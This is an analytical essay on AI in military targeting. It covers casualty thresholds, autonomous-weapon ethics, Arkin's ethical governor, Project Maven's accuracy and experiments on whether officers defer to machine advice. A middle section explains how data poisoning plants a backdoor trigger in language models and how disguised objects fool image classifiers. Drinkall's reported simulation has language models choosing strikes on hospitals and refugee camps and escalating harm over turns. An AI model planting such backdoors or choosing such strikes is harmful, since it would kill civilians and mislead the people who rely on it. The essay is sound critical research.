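So whoever sets the threshold makes a moral choice, perhaps months before any strike, and that person may well be an engineer who thinks of it as tuning. How much the choice matters depends on how officers use the list. If they investigate every name properly, a lenient threshold mostly adds to their work, but if they don't, many of the 4,900 civilians could die.

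### When is harm "excessive"?

To apply the rule of proportionality, a program would need estimates of the civilian harm and the military advantage, and a standard for how much harm a given advantage justifies. There is no accepted standard. Armies already use software to estimate harm, but advantage is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the enemy would have done otherwise and on how much the attacker's commander values it.

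Schuller thinks most military leaders would agree about the extremes. They would not bomb an orphanage to kill one foot soldier on its roof, but they would also reject a ban on every attack that might kill a civilian, since an army under such a ban would lose. On the cases in between, he writes, people agree to disagree. Armies could tolerate this disagreement because they left the decision to commanders, whom others rarely second-guessed.

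The obvious proxy is a casualty ceiling, the maximum number of civilian deaths that an attack may be expected to cause. Israeli sources have reportedly described such ceilings. A ceiling is easy to check, but it doesn't weigh the expected deaths against the attack's military advantage. A limit of five would apply equally to an army's headquarters and a lone sentry. Under that limit, an attack at noon that is expected to kill four civilians would pass even if no civilians would be there at midnight, although the duty to take precautions may require waiting. The limit also applies to one strike at a time, so a hundred permitted attacks could kill 500 civilians. Staff under pressure can also start to treat the limit as a number of deaths they are free to cause.

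An army could set different ceilings on civilian harm for different ranks of enemy. That would take military advantage into account, but only through another proxy, rank. A senior member who has quarrelled with his organisation may matter less than the junior technician who repairs its rockets.

*Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested human judgment, including that of military officers, which critics sometimes assume is correct and impossible for machines to copy. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academics from 11 countries who work on law or the morality of war, and 234 military officers. The study examined whether experts agreed with each other, whether their answers changed with relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. Experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant facts. *Facts,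 Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, describes an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics that had a similar result for targeted killings.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about an experiment of this kind, starts from the finding that experts could not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilians an attack may kill. It casts serious doubt on whether such experts can give practical guidance, and suggests using virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, to think about proportionality.

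Because experts disagree about what counts as excessive, engineers have no agreed answer to program. They could use the median of the experts' answers, which would at least be consistent, but it isn't clear why a median should settle the question. The disagreement also weakens the objection that machines fall short of the human standard, since critics can't point to one if every officer applies a different standard. Critics can still argue that an officer may notice something about the case that nobody thought to include in the formula.

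### A goal that works too well

Schuller's second imaginary weapon shows how a decent aim can lead to a cruel method. "Surrender Bot" is a robot with a powerful laser that enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the soldiers. Its owners want to win with as few enemy deaths as possible, so they let it learn in the field which uses of the laser make people surrender. It might learn to hit the weapons in people's hands, which would be ideal, but it might also learn to wound one person badly so that his screams make the others surrender.

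The law forbids causing unnecessary suffering, so the designers would have to write that limit into the program. They could rule out blinding, which a treaty already bans, then injuries to the knees, genitals and so on. Schuller argues that they must assume the robot may do anything they have not ruled out, because it lacks the common sense and decency that make some acts unlikely in a person. Alternatively, they could allow the robot only to kill instantly or wait. This would make it predictable but not much more useful than older weapons, and more enemy soldiers would probably die.

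He considers suffering even harder to quantify than proportionality, which can at least be measured against the military advantage. Still, he would judge each system by its task, and he expects some to be lawful.

### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that engineers have solved all of this and the weapons follow the law of war more accurately than soldiers do. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets under certain conditions but never requires them, so soldiers and commanders can always do less than it allows. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon could end this selective use of force and use all the force the law permits, all the time, against every legitimate target.

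The central example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature instead of a Fascist.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on the soldier's freedom to choose. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, principle or whim, and the person in his sights can hope that he will. They regard this openness as part of the human dignity of both people. Resting the case on choice avoids Heller's reply to reading the story as an argument about compassion, which is that the count must include soldiers who feel none and kill civilians deliberately.

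The argument also bears on the speed at which software produces targets, a point Shany and Shereshevsky raise only in a footnote. A force that runs out of prepared targets, as NATO members have, must hold back. They see a real danger that suffering will escalate significantly if software keeps the list full and nothing else stops the force from attacking everything on it. Restraint would then depend on somebody deciding to stop, because a practical limit would have disappeared even though the law had not changed.

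They do not extend their main argument to decision-support software. They write that an officer who follows a recommendation has chosen to do so and could have refused, even if he felt pressed to agree. They also suppose that officers defer to software about whether a target is legitimate, not about whether to spare a legitimate one. This seems too generous when lists are long. An officer with three hundred names is formally as free to ask whether each man needs to die as an officer with three, but he has much less opportunity to do so.

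A commander who wants a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, delay or tell someone. Autonomous weapons would do whatever the people with access had set them to do. It is hard to say how much protection this removes, because many soldiers have obeyed criminal orders, and Shany and Shereshevsky themselves mention that soldiers face pressure from their peers to break the law.

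A fair objection is that a commander can program restraint. Rules of engagement, an army's own instructions on when to use force, are often stricter than the law, and a machine could follow them exactly. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument would be weaker if a machine could hold back where the law permits force, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it, though they see few signs that states plan to build such a machine. But general restraint is easier to program than the restraint Orwell showed toward a soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. An army can tell a machine to leave retreating soldiers alone, but nobody would have thought to add a rule for Orwell's case.

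### The ethical governor

Arkin tried to build a machine that refuses. In 2009 he and two colleagues at Georgia Tech, with funding from the US Army Research Office, presented a prototype of an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It was meant to work like this:

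1. The robot's software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or that it is close to a medical facility.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the rules of engagement for that mission. If one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which.
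4. If none applies, it checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
5. If they do, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It blocks the attack if even the best option does more harm than a table allows.

The fourth step partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky, because legal permission alone would never make this robot shoot. But once a rule of engagement obliges it to attack, it cannot hold back out of mercy.

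The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. Its software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other scenario an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected weapon release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

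This showed that a program can apply written prohibitions and search for a less harmful option, but not that a robot can recognise a funeral. The team assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible, and in both scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy. The weapon effects were also hypothetical. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.

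Prohibitions are easier to write than aims. "Do not damage a hospital" requires no estimate of what a hospital is worth, and a rule that is slightly too strict errs on the side of sparing people. The rule still depends on a correct record of where the hospitals are. The governor also needs a threshold of certainty for treating someone as a combatant. People set that threshold before the mission, so the safeguard itself depends on the same choice between the 27 percent list and the 67 percent list.

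The team's proportionality table has five levels of military necessity and four levels of harm to civilians. At necessity level 2 the robot may cause low harm, at level 3 medium harm, and at level 5 any amount. These values were only examples, but somebody would have to fill in the 20 cells of a real table and then assign a necessity level to each target. The team rated the targets in its scenarios at 2, which it called relatively low, but later described the necessity of attacking the convoy as moderate.

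The design also let the operator override the machine's refusal. Changing the rules that encode the law of war would have taken special permission from two people, but each rule had a switch that marked it as active or inactive. A commander who wanted the cemetery attacked would have had to persuade whoever controlled that switch.

### Written thresholds and unwritten ones

Supporters of software can argue that this is still an improvement. Every officer who approves an attack applies some threshold of certainty and some limit on civilian deaths, usually without stating either, and the proportionality research suggests that the limits differ widely. Once an army writes the numbers down, a lawyer can ask who approved them. Analysts can rerun last month's list with a stricter threshold and see how many names would be removed. If the limit on civilian deaths is too high, the army can lower it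 everywhere on the same day.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that human judgment is safer because nobody has reduced it to a number, but it doesn't fix a bad proxy. If a list is built on phone contacts, a stricter setting will shorten it without showing which of the remaining men are fighters, and a fighter's doctor may have one of the highest scores.

An army can also loosen a written threshold as quickly as it can tighten one. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that specifying judgments in advance encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top. A commander who wants more targets from fifty officers has to tell them to be less careful, and some may object or ask for the order in writing. With software, one person may be able to loosen the threshold by changing a setting, and lower-ranking officers may notice only that the target list has grown.

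## Tests of models on manipulated, unfamiliar and legally difficult inputs

Anyone who sets a threshold assumes that a score of 0.9 will mean the same in next month's fighting as it did in testing. That assumption can be false if an enemy has tampered with the software's training data or disguised a truck so that the software misidentifies it. It can also be false without any deceit, for example if it has snowed and the training pictures showed hardly any tanks in snow.

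The remedy for an error depends on its cause. If engineers find falsified training data, they have to remove it and retrain the model. A disguise, however, can cause errors even in a model trained on sound data. Unfamiliar weather or terrain involves no deliberate manipulation, and it can affect every object in view at once. An outdated record, like the one at Minab, can lead to a wrong result even when software reads it perfectly.

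### Falsified training data

Data poisoning means changing the examples a model learns from in order to change what it learns. The crudest method is to mislabel a large share of the examples. This lowers accuracy generally, so ordinary testing should catch it. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds examples that link a wrong answer to a particular cue, and the finished model works normally until the cue appears. An army could test such a model on ten thousand ordinary pictures, get an excellent result and still miss the backdoor.

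In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much falsified training material it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of several sizes on text that included documents in which a certain phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as models grew.

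Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as playing down reports of civilians near a target. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which should be difficult with drone footage on a classified network and easier with public text. Some military language models are built from public ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a planning tool that Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3, among American military projects. Defense Llama may have inherited whatever Llama 3 learned from the web.

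ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group) warns that a poisoned model could consistently mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time. The claim about detection seems too strong for images, since an operator who looks at one may well see that the vehicle is a bus. It is more convincing for a risk score based on phone records, because the operator has no image to check.

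### Altered objects

The best-known disguised object is a plastic turtle that MIT researchers 3D-printed in 2017, with a shell pattern that made a Google image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. ARI cites a case in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made software classify it as a speed limit sign. The programs in these demonstrations are old, but later research has only reduced the weakness, not removed it.

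Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, tested image classifiers on a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as ships, dogs and trucks. The best classifiers label nearly all of these correctly. In the test, a program altered each picture to fool the classifier, changing no pixel by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range, which people hardly notice. Classifiers without special training usually mislabel almost every altered picture. The team's best model, which had trained on altered pictures, labeled 74 percent of them correctly. The team predicted that larger models and more data would slowly raise this to about 90 percent and no further.

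In a small trial, the team showed people altered pictures that had fooled the model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 percent too. Some of the alterations had changed what the picture seemed to show, so the people's mistakes weren't due to carelessness. This makes 90 percent a fairer standard than 100, and the best model fell about 16 points short of it.

Neither figure predicts results in combat. The attacker program could adjust every pixel, while an enemy has only paint and netting and cannot control the viewing angle, the dust or the distance. But an enemy does not have to keep the changes too small to notice. A tank crew can use a disguise that looks strange from the ground if it works from above.

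Supporters of software value investigators' ability to rerun a program with one input changed, but an enemy can do this too. ARI points out that wherever outputs are a reproducible function of inputs, a capable opponent can engineer inputs that produce the wrong output. Someone who captured a drone with its classifier intact could try thousands of patterns until one fooled it.

### How accurate is Maven?

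Project Maven's vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live video and satellite images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the platform can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Whether it can depends partly on how many of the boxes are right, which the public knows little about. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Most of the figures come from journalists, especially Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026.

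A week after the first combat trials began in December 2017, Project Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One. This is the earliest figure and the most favorable. But Kraus reports from Manson's book that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

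Both could be true of the same software. If Maven put boxes around 80 of the 100 people in a video and also around 100 bushes and rocks, 56 percent of its boxes would be wrong. Similarly, a program could find 90 percent of the fighters in a city and still list more civilians than fighters.

The only published comparison with soldiers concerns tanks. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot, a news-sharing platform. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) dates the Bloomberg report to February 2024. A change of terrain had a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front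 of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

| Task and conditions | Result | Source | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, vehicles and buildings in drone video, Middle East | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine, from Defense One | Almost 9 years |
| Objects in drone video, Somalia | Over half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson | About 8 to 9 years |
| Models used in Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson | Test undated, book from 2026 |
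| Tanks in several kinds of image | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | Nordot, from Bloomberg | Over 2½ years |

These figures are evidence that one model's performance can halve when the background changes, but they don't show how well the software works today, because the Army has retrained it many times since. The problem isn't new. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, describes the automated image analysis of earlier decades as brittle in changing weather, light and terrain.

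Manson described more such failures in interviews. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she explains that Maven wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. It also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she recounts that spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship at sea. In Somalia, the software examined each video frame separately and might detect an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so the boxes marking objects flickered until the operators switched the software off.

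Exercises can hide these problems because the organisers choose what there is to find. In the Army's first Scarlet Dragon experiment, in late 2020, an algorithm looked for an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable stood in for a real tank, but in a war it would be a decoy, and software that labelled it a tank would be wrong.

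### Comparing soldiers and software

If soldiers identify 84 percent of tanks, they get about one in six wrong, and camouflage and decoys fool them too. The drop to 30 percent in snow also looks worse than it should beside the 84 percent, because soldiers probably do worse in snow too. Nordot gives no figure for soldiers in snow.

The comparison also leaves out how much footage people and software can each get through. Ekelhof reported that analysts got through only 10 to 15 percent of drone footage. An analyst who recognises 84 percent of the tanks in 15 percent of the footage finds about 13 tanks in every 100. Software that recognises 60 percent and processes all the footage finds 60, along with an unknown number of false alarms that somebody has to check. These percentages come from different settings, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it explains why an army might want software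 that is worse than its soldiers at recognising tanks.

Software also detects things that people overlook. During a raid in Somalia, an early Maven model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. If a soldier missed 16 tanks in 100, Maven missed 40, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about six of the same tanks. Their misses are surely related to some extent, since a tank under a good camouflage net is hard for anyone to find.

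The kind of error the software makes is a stronger argument against it than the number of errors. When a soldier misses a tank, the reason is usually one that another person can understand, such as a net, a shadow or fatigue, and rarely a change in brightness that nobody can see. A classifier can fail on a picture that looks clear to everyone, and every copy of the classifier shares the failure. People looking at the picture can overrule the software at a glance, but if nobody is looking, the output may give no sign that anything is wrong.

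### Defences and what they cost

Training on altered pictures is the usual defence against disguises. Bartoldson and colleagues' model, trained this way, labelled about 94 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary models label nearly all of them correctly. An army using such a model would therefore lose about six points of accuracy on unaltered pictures to gain protection against altered ones, and that protection is weaker against kinds of alteration that were not included in the training.

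Models that struggle on unfamiliar terrain need new training data. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In 2022 the Americans gathered more satellite pictures of Ukraine, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Bateman and Manson say this helped the software start finding things. But retraining so quickly makes it easier for an enemy to falsify the data. The enemy could park decoys where satellites will photograph them, and people who label thousands of pictures in a night have little time to check whether every tank is real. An army that accepts only carefully verified pictures reduces this risk, but it will have to fight for longer with software trained on pictures of other countries.

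Regular testing also helps. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that in 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was testing its algorithms every 90 days, with people standing over the analysts as the software labelled objects. The corps's deputy commander gave the system a C. Because 90 days is about the length of a season, a model that passed in autumn could be used in snow for the first time well before its next test.

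An army can also limit where it uses the software. American planners have told Manson that they would accept more errors in a stretch of open sea that civilian ships had been given time to leave than in a city. This limit does not reduce the software's accuracy, but it depends on every fishing crew having heard the warning to leave.

ARI trusts people to recognise tricks that algorithms can't. The same paper argues that operators under time pressure end up approving whatever the software proposes. Together these claims imply that human review is the weakest defence during intense fighting, when an enemy has most reason to attack the software.

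### Language models in a simulated war

All these tests measure whether software can identify an object. Drinkall tested which targets language models select when the targets are already correctly labelled. In each simulation, copies of one model played six unnamed nations in an air war that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and a further prompt summarised the results for the next turn. Of the listed actions, 15 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

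Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 thirty times each, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall used strikes on civilian targets to measure breaches of distinction, and dual-use strikes to measure behaviour in the legal grey zone, since such attacks may be lawful but require a judgement about proportionality. To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall assigned each kind of dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value averaged from three real attacks in a database of armed conflicts, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

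| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

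All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and all three chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. A test that asks a model a single question, with no earlier turns, would not reveal this escalation. Mavi and colleagues, whose 2025 work Drinkall discusses, gave models openly unlawful orders and counted refusals, but a model that refused those orders could still propose bombing a hospital later in a simulated war.

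The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in their dual-use strikes, and attacks on civilians did not vary significantly by region. A single simulation involves up to 252 choices, many of them diplomatic, so even Llama attacked a civilian target in only about 1.4 percent of its choices. That low rate is less reassuring because the target list explicitly identified the hospital as a hospital.

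The average casualty value is a poor measure by itself. A model that bombed one hospital and nothing else would score 210. If it bombed the same hospital and a hundred bridges, its score would fall to about 7, although it would have killed more people.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged the models to attack. The models also played governments, without a targeting board or a legal adviser, which is quite different from drafting options for an officer. All three are general-purpose models that now have successors, and a military version might behave differently. Most importantly, the study did not compare the models with people. Officers playing the same game might also bomb the airport, because they would know that nobody would die.

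Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a language model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The results support this for the study's prompts and list of actions. The study varied no wording except the region, and Drinkall expects that the set-up strongly influenced the results. An army that wanted to rank models for its own use would have to repeat the exercise with its own instructions and might get a different order.

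## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice about targets

An officer can prevent harm by rejecting a language model's proposal to bomb a hospital. Many lawyers and ethicists doubt that officers would do so, because they expect people to defer to computers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that scholars have repeated this claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. Five experiments have tested parts of the claim, using military tasks, military participants or both. On the whole, they found less deference than the critics expected, though one of the main results depends on an odd way of counting.

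### Scoring a response to advice

In the simplest design, a participant gives an answer, sees the advice and may then change the answer. The researchers know the right answer and decide at random whether the advice is right. If only two answers are possible, such as friend or enemy, there are four combinations, because the participant's first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong.

| First answer | Advice | If the participant keeps the answer | If the participant changes it |
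|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No test, since both agree | An error that the advice didn't cause |
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Possible automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | Correct use |
| Wrong | Wrong | No test, since both agree | A lucky change |

An experiment can show how people treat advice only when the advice contradicts their own judgment, because someone who was right and hears that the software agrees has no reason to change their answer.

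A single round is weak evidence of bias, even if a person follows the software's advice despite a contradiction. An officer who identifies 80 percent of aircraft correctly will do better if he always follows software that identifies 95 percent correctly, though he will follow wrong advice five times in a hundred. To call this bias, a researcher has to show over many rounds that the officer relies on the software more than its accuracy warrants.

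Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's choice of human forecasters over superior algorithms. Aversion is hard to measure because a person who ignores software might also have ignored a colleague. An experiment can distinguish aversion to algorithms from a general resistance to advice only if some participants get the same advice from a human source.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

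*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that in Russia and China they covered only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

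After most of the real rounds, a supposed team member offered an identification. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, most often when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, they changed it more often for an AI than for a human.

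Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that the effect of AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with questions about familiarity and experience and a short quiz. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their knowledge. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

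The 16 percent figure is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to roughly 0.9, and only 25 of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

Switching is also a poor measure of bias, because it includes every change from a wrong answer to a right one. An appendix gives better evidence, from people who had done badly during practice and then received AI advice. Among those who knew least about AI, only about half of the changes made in response to the advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. So some knowledge of AI seems to have helped people choose which advice to take.

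Many participants were close to guessing. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced an average of 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so it would be odd to call that bias. People who got every practice round right switched in about 18 percent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right.

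Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel, since they saw no reason why the two groups should differ on this task, but their next study gave them a reason to think they might.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

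The cadets also changed their answers only about half as often. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference, but they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, because the cadets responded to evidence of testing rather than to the word "AI".

Trusting a well-tested adviser more is reasonable outside the experiment, but it did not help the cadets in it. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets believed a description, so a supplier might win the same trust by calling its software extensively tested, even if the tests were poor.

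The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Cadets apparently rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that military training did nothing to reduce that aversion.

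The article says that this analysis used only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported totals seem too large for that. Everyone had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice and the civilians about 1,560. The article reports 516 and 1,592. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the participant only about half the time, so counting only those cases should have given totals about half as large.

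The rejection rates support the same conclusion. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, cadets "rejected" that advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or about nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe unless the count includes every case in which a cadet was already right, learned that the software agreed and kept the answer.

A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice. On that assumption, correct advice contradicted a cadet about 59 times, and the cadet refused to switch in about half of those cases. Civilians refused in about four-fifths. Even if the civilians' first answers were right 65 percent of the time, they would have refused in over 70 percent. These estimates are shaky, especially the one for cadets, which depends on few trials. But the two groups may well differ in how they treat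 correct advice, despite the nearly identical percentages in the article. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse than civilians, and they may have given up on that prediction too soon.

The result on wrong advice is more robust. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it is 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These figures are about twice the 3.9 and 9.0 percent because the model leaves out trials with right advice. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and background in AI. The estimates are considerably uncertain, with plausible values for cadets ranging from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

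Military training is only one possible explanation. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that this raised the cadets' scores on knowledge of AI, but argue that the comparison is still valid because recognising an aircraft takes no technical knowledge. The task may have stayed equally hard for that reason, but three years of seeing chatbots make things up could have made anyone less willing to believe an algorithm. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a very small amount of course credit.

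Relying less on machines is not always a sign of better judgment. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes research by Logg and colleagues in which experienced forecasters took less algorithmic advice than lay people and were less accurate as a result. The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is good news only if they still took enough of the right advice, which is unclear from the article's figures.

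### Approving strikes on a replica

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross studied a task closer to a targeting officer's work than the narrow one of identifying an aircraft. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), their article on the experiments, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the University of Haifa's announcement of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would judge intelligence on targets from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the analysts because the AI had limitations and it was hard to hold anyone accountable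 for it.

According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, makes the slightly weaker claim that features explaining the AI's output reduced participants' aversion to AI. Neither account gives the size of the difference.

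This is the most relevant of the five experiments, because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to attack. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that decision-support software threatens to erode restraint in war, but Shereshevsky stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

The result shows that participants were warier of machines than of people, but not that they judged the machine's proposals well. If 80 of 100 proposed strikes are sound and 20 are mistaken, a group that approves 75 without looking closely will approve about 60 sound strikes and 15 mistaken ones. If the proposals come from a machine and general unease cuts the group's approvals to 60, it will approve about 48 sound strikes and 12 mistaken ones, so one approved strike in five is still a mistake. If the group had spotted the mistakes, it could have approved 60 strikes that were all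 sound.

People who prefer advice from humans to advice from machines may still rubber-stamp both. They could approve 95 percent of an analyst's proposals and 85 percent of a program's while examining hardly any of them. To test for this, experimenters would have to include proposals they know are wrong and count how many the participants approve.

Whether "aversion" is a fair word also depends on how accurate the software is. If it makes more mistakes than human analysts, people should trust it less, especially when many civilians could die. If it makes fewer, distrusting it could lead people to miss real targets or rely on worse intelligence.

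The effect of explanations needs the same care. According to the abstract, they promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which would be valuable, but the reported effect on approvals was to bring approval of the machine's proposals level with approval of the analysts'. Explanations are a safeguard if they lead people to accept sound proposals and reject mistaken ones, but not if they just make people accept more proposals of both kinds. Since a language model's stated reasons can mislead, an army should want to know which effect its system's explanations have.

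### Labels on a video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested how 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most in their third year, decided whether to fire. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. The gunners watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

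In each clip a stranger, played by a volunteer, approached the soldiers. In some clips the stranger wore civilian or military clothes and carried a rifle or a camera. In others the stranger was a man or a woman with a phone or a gun. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of image-recognition software. These labels were sometimes wrong. The researchers then checked whether the labels made the correct decision, to shoot or to hold fire, more or less likely.

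Dobos and colleagues detected no effect in either direction. They suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels no significant weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. They also warn that it would be hasty to expect the same result in combat.

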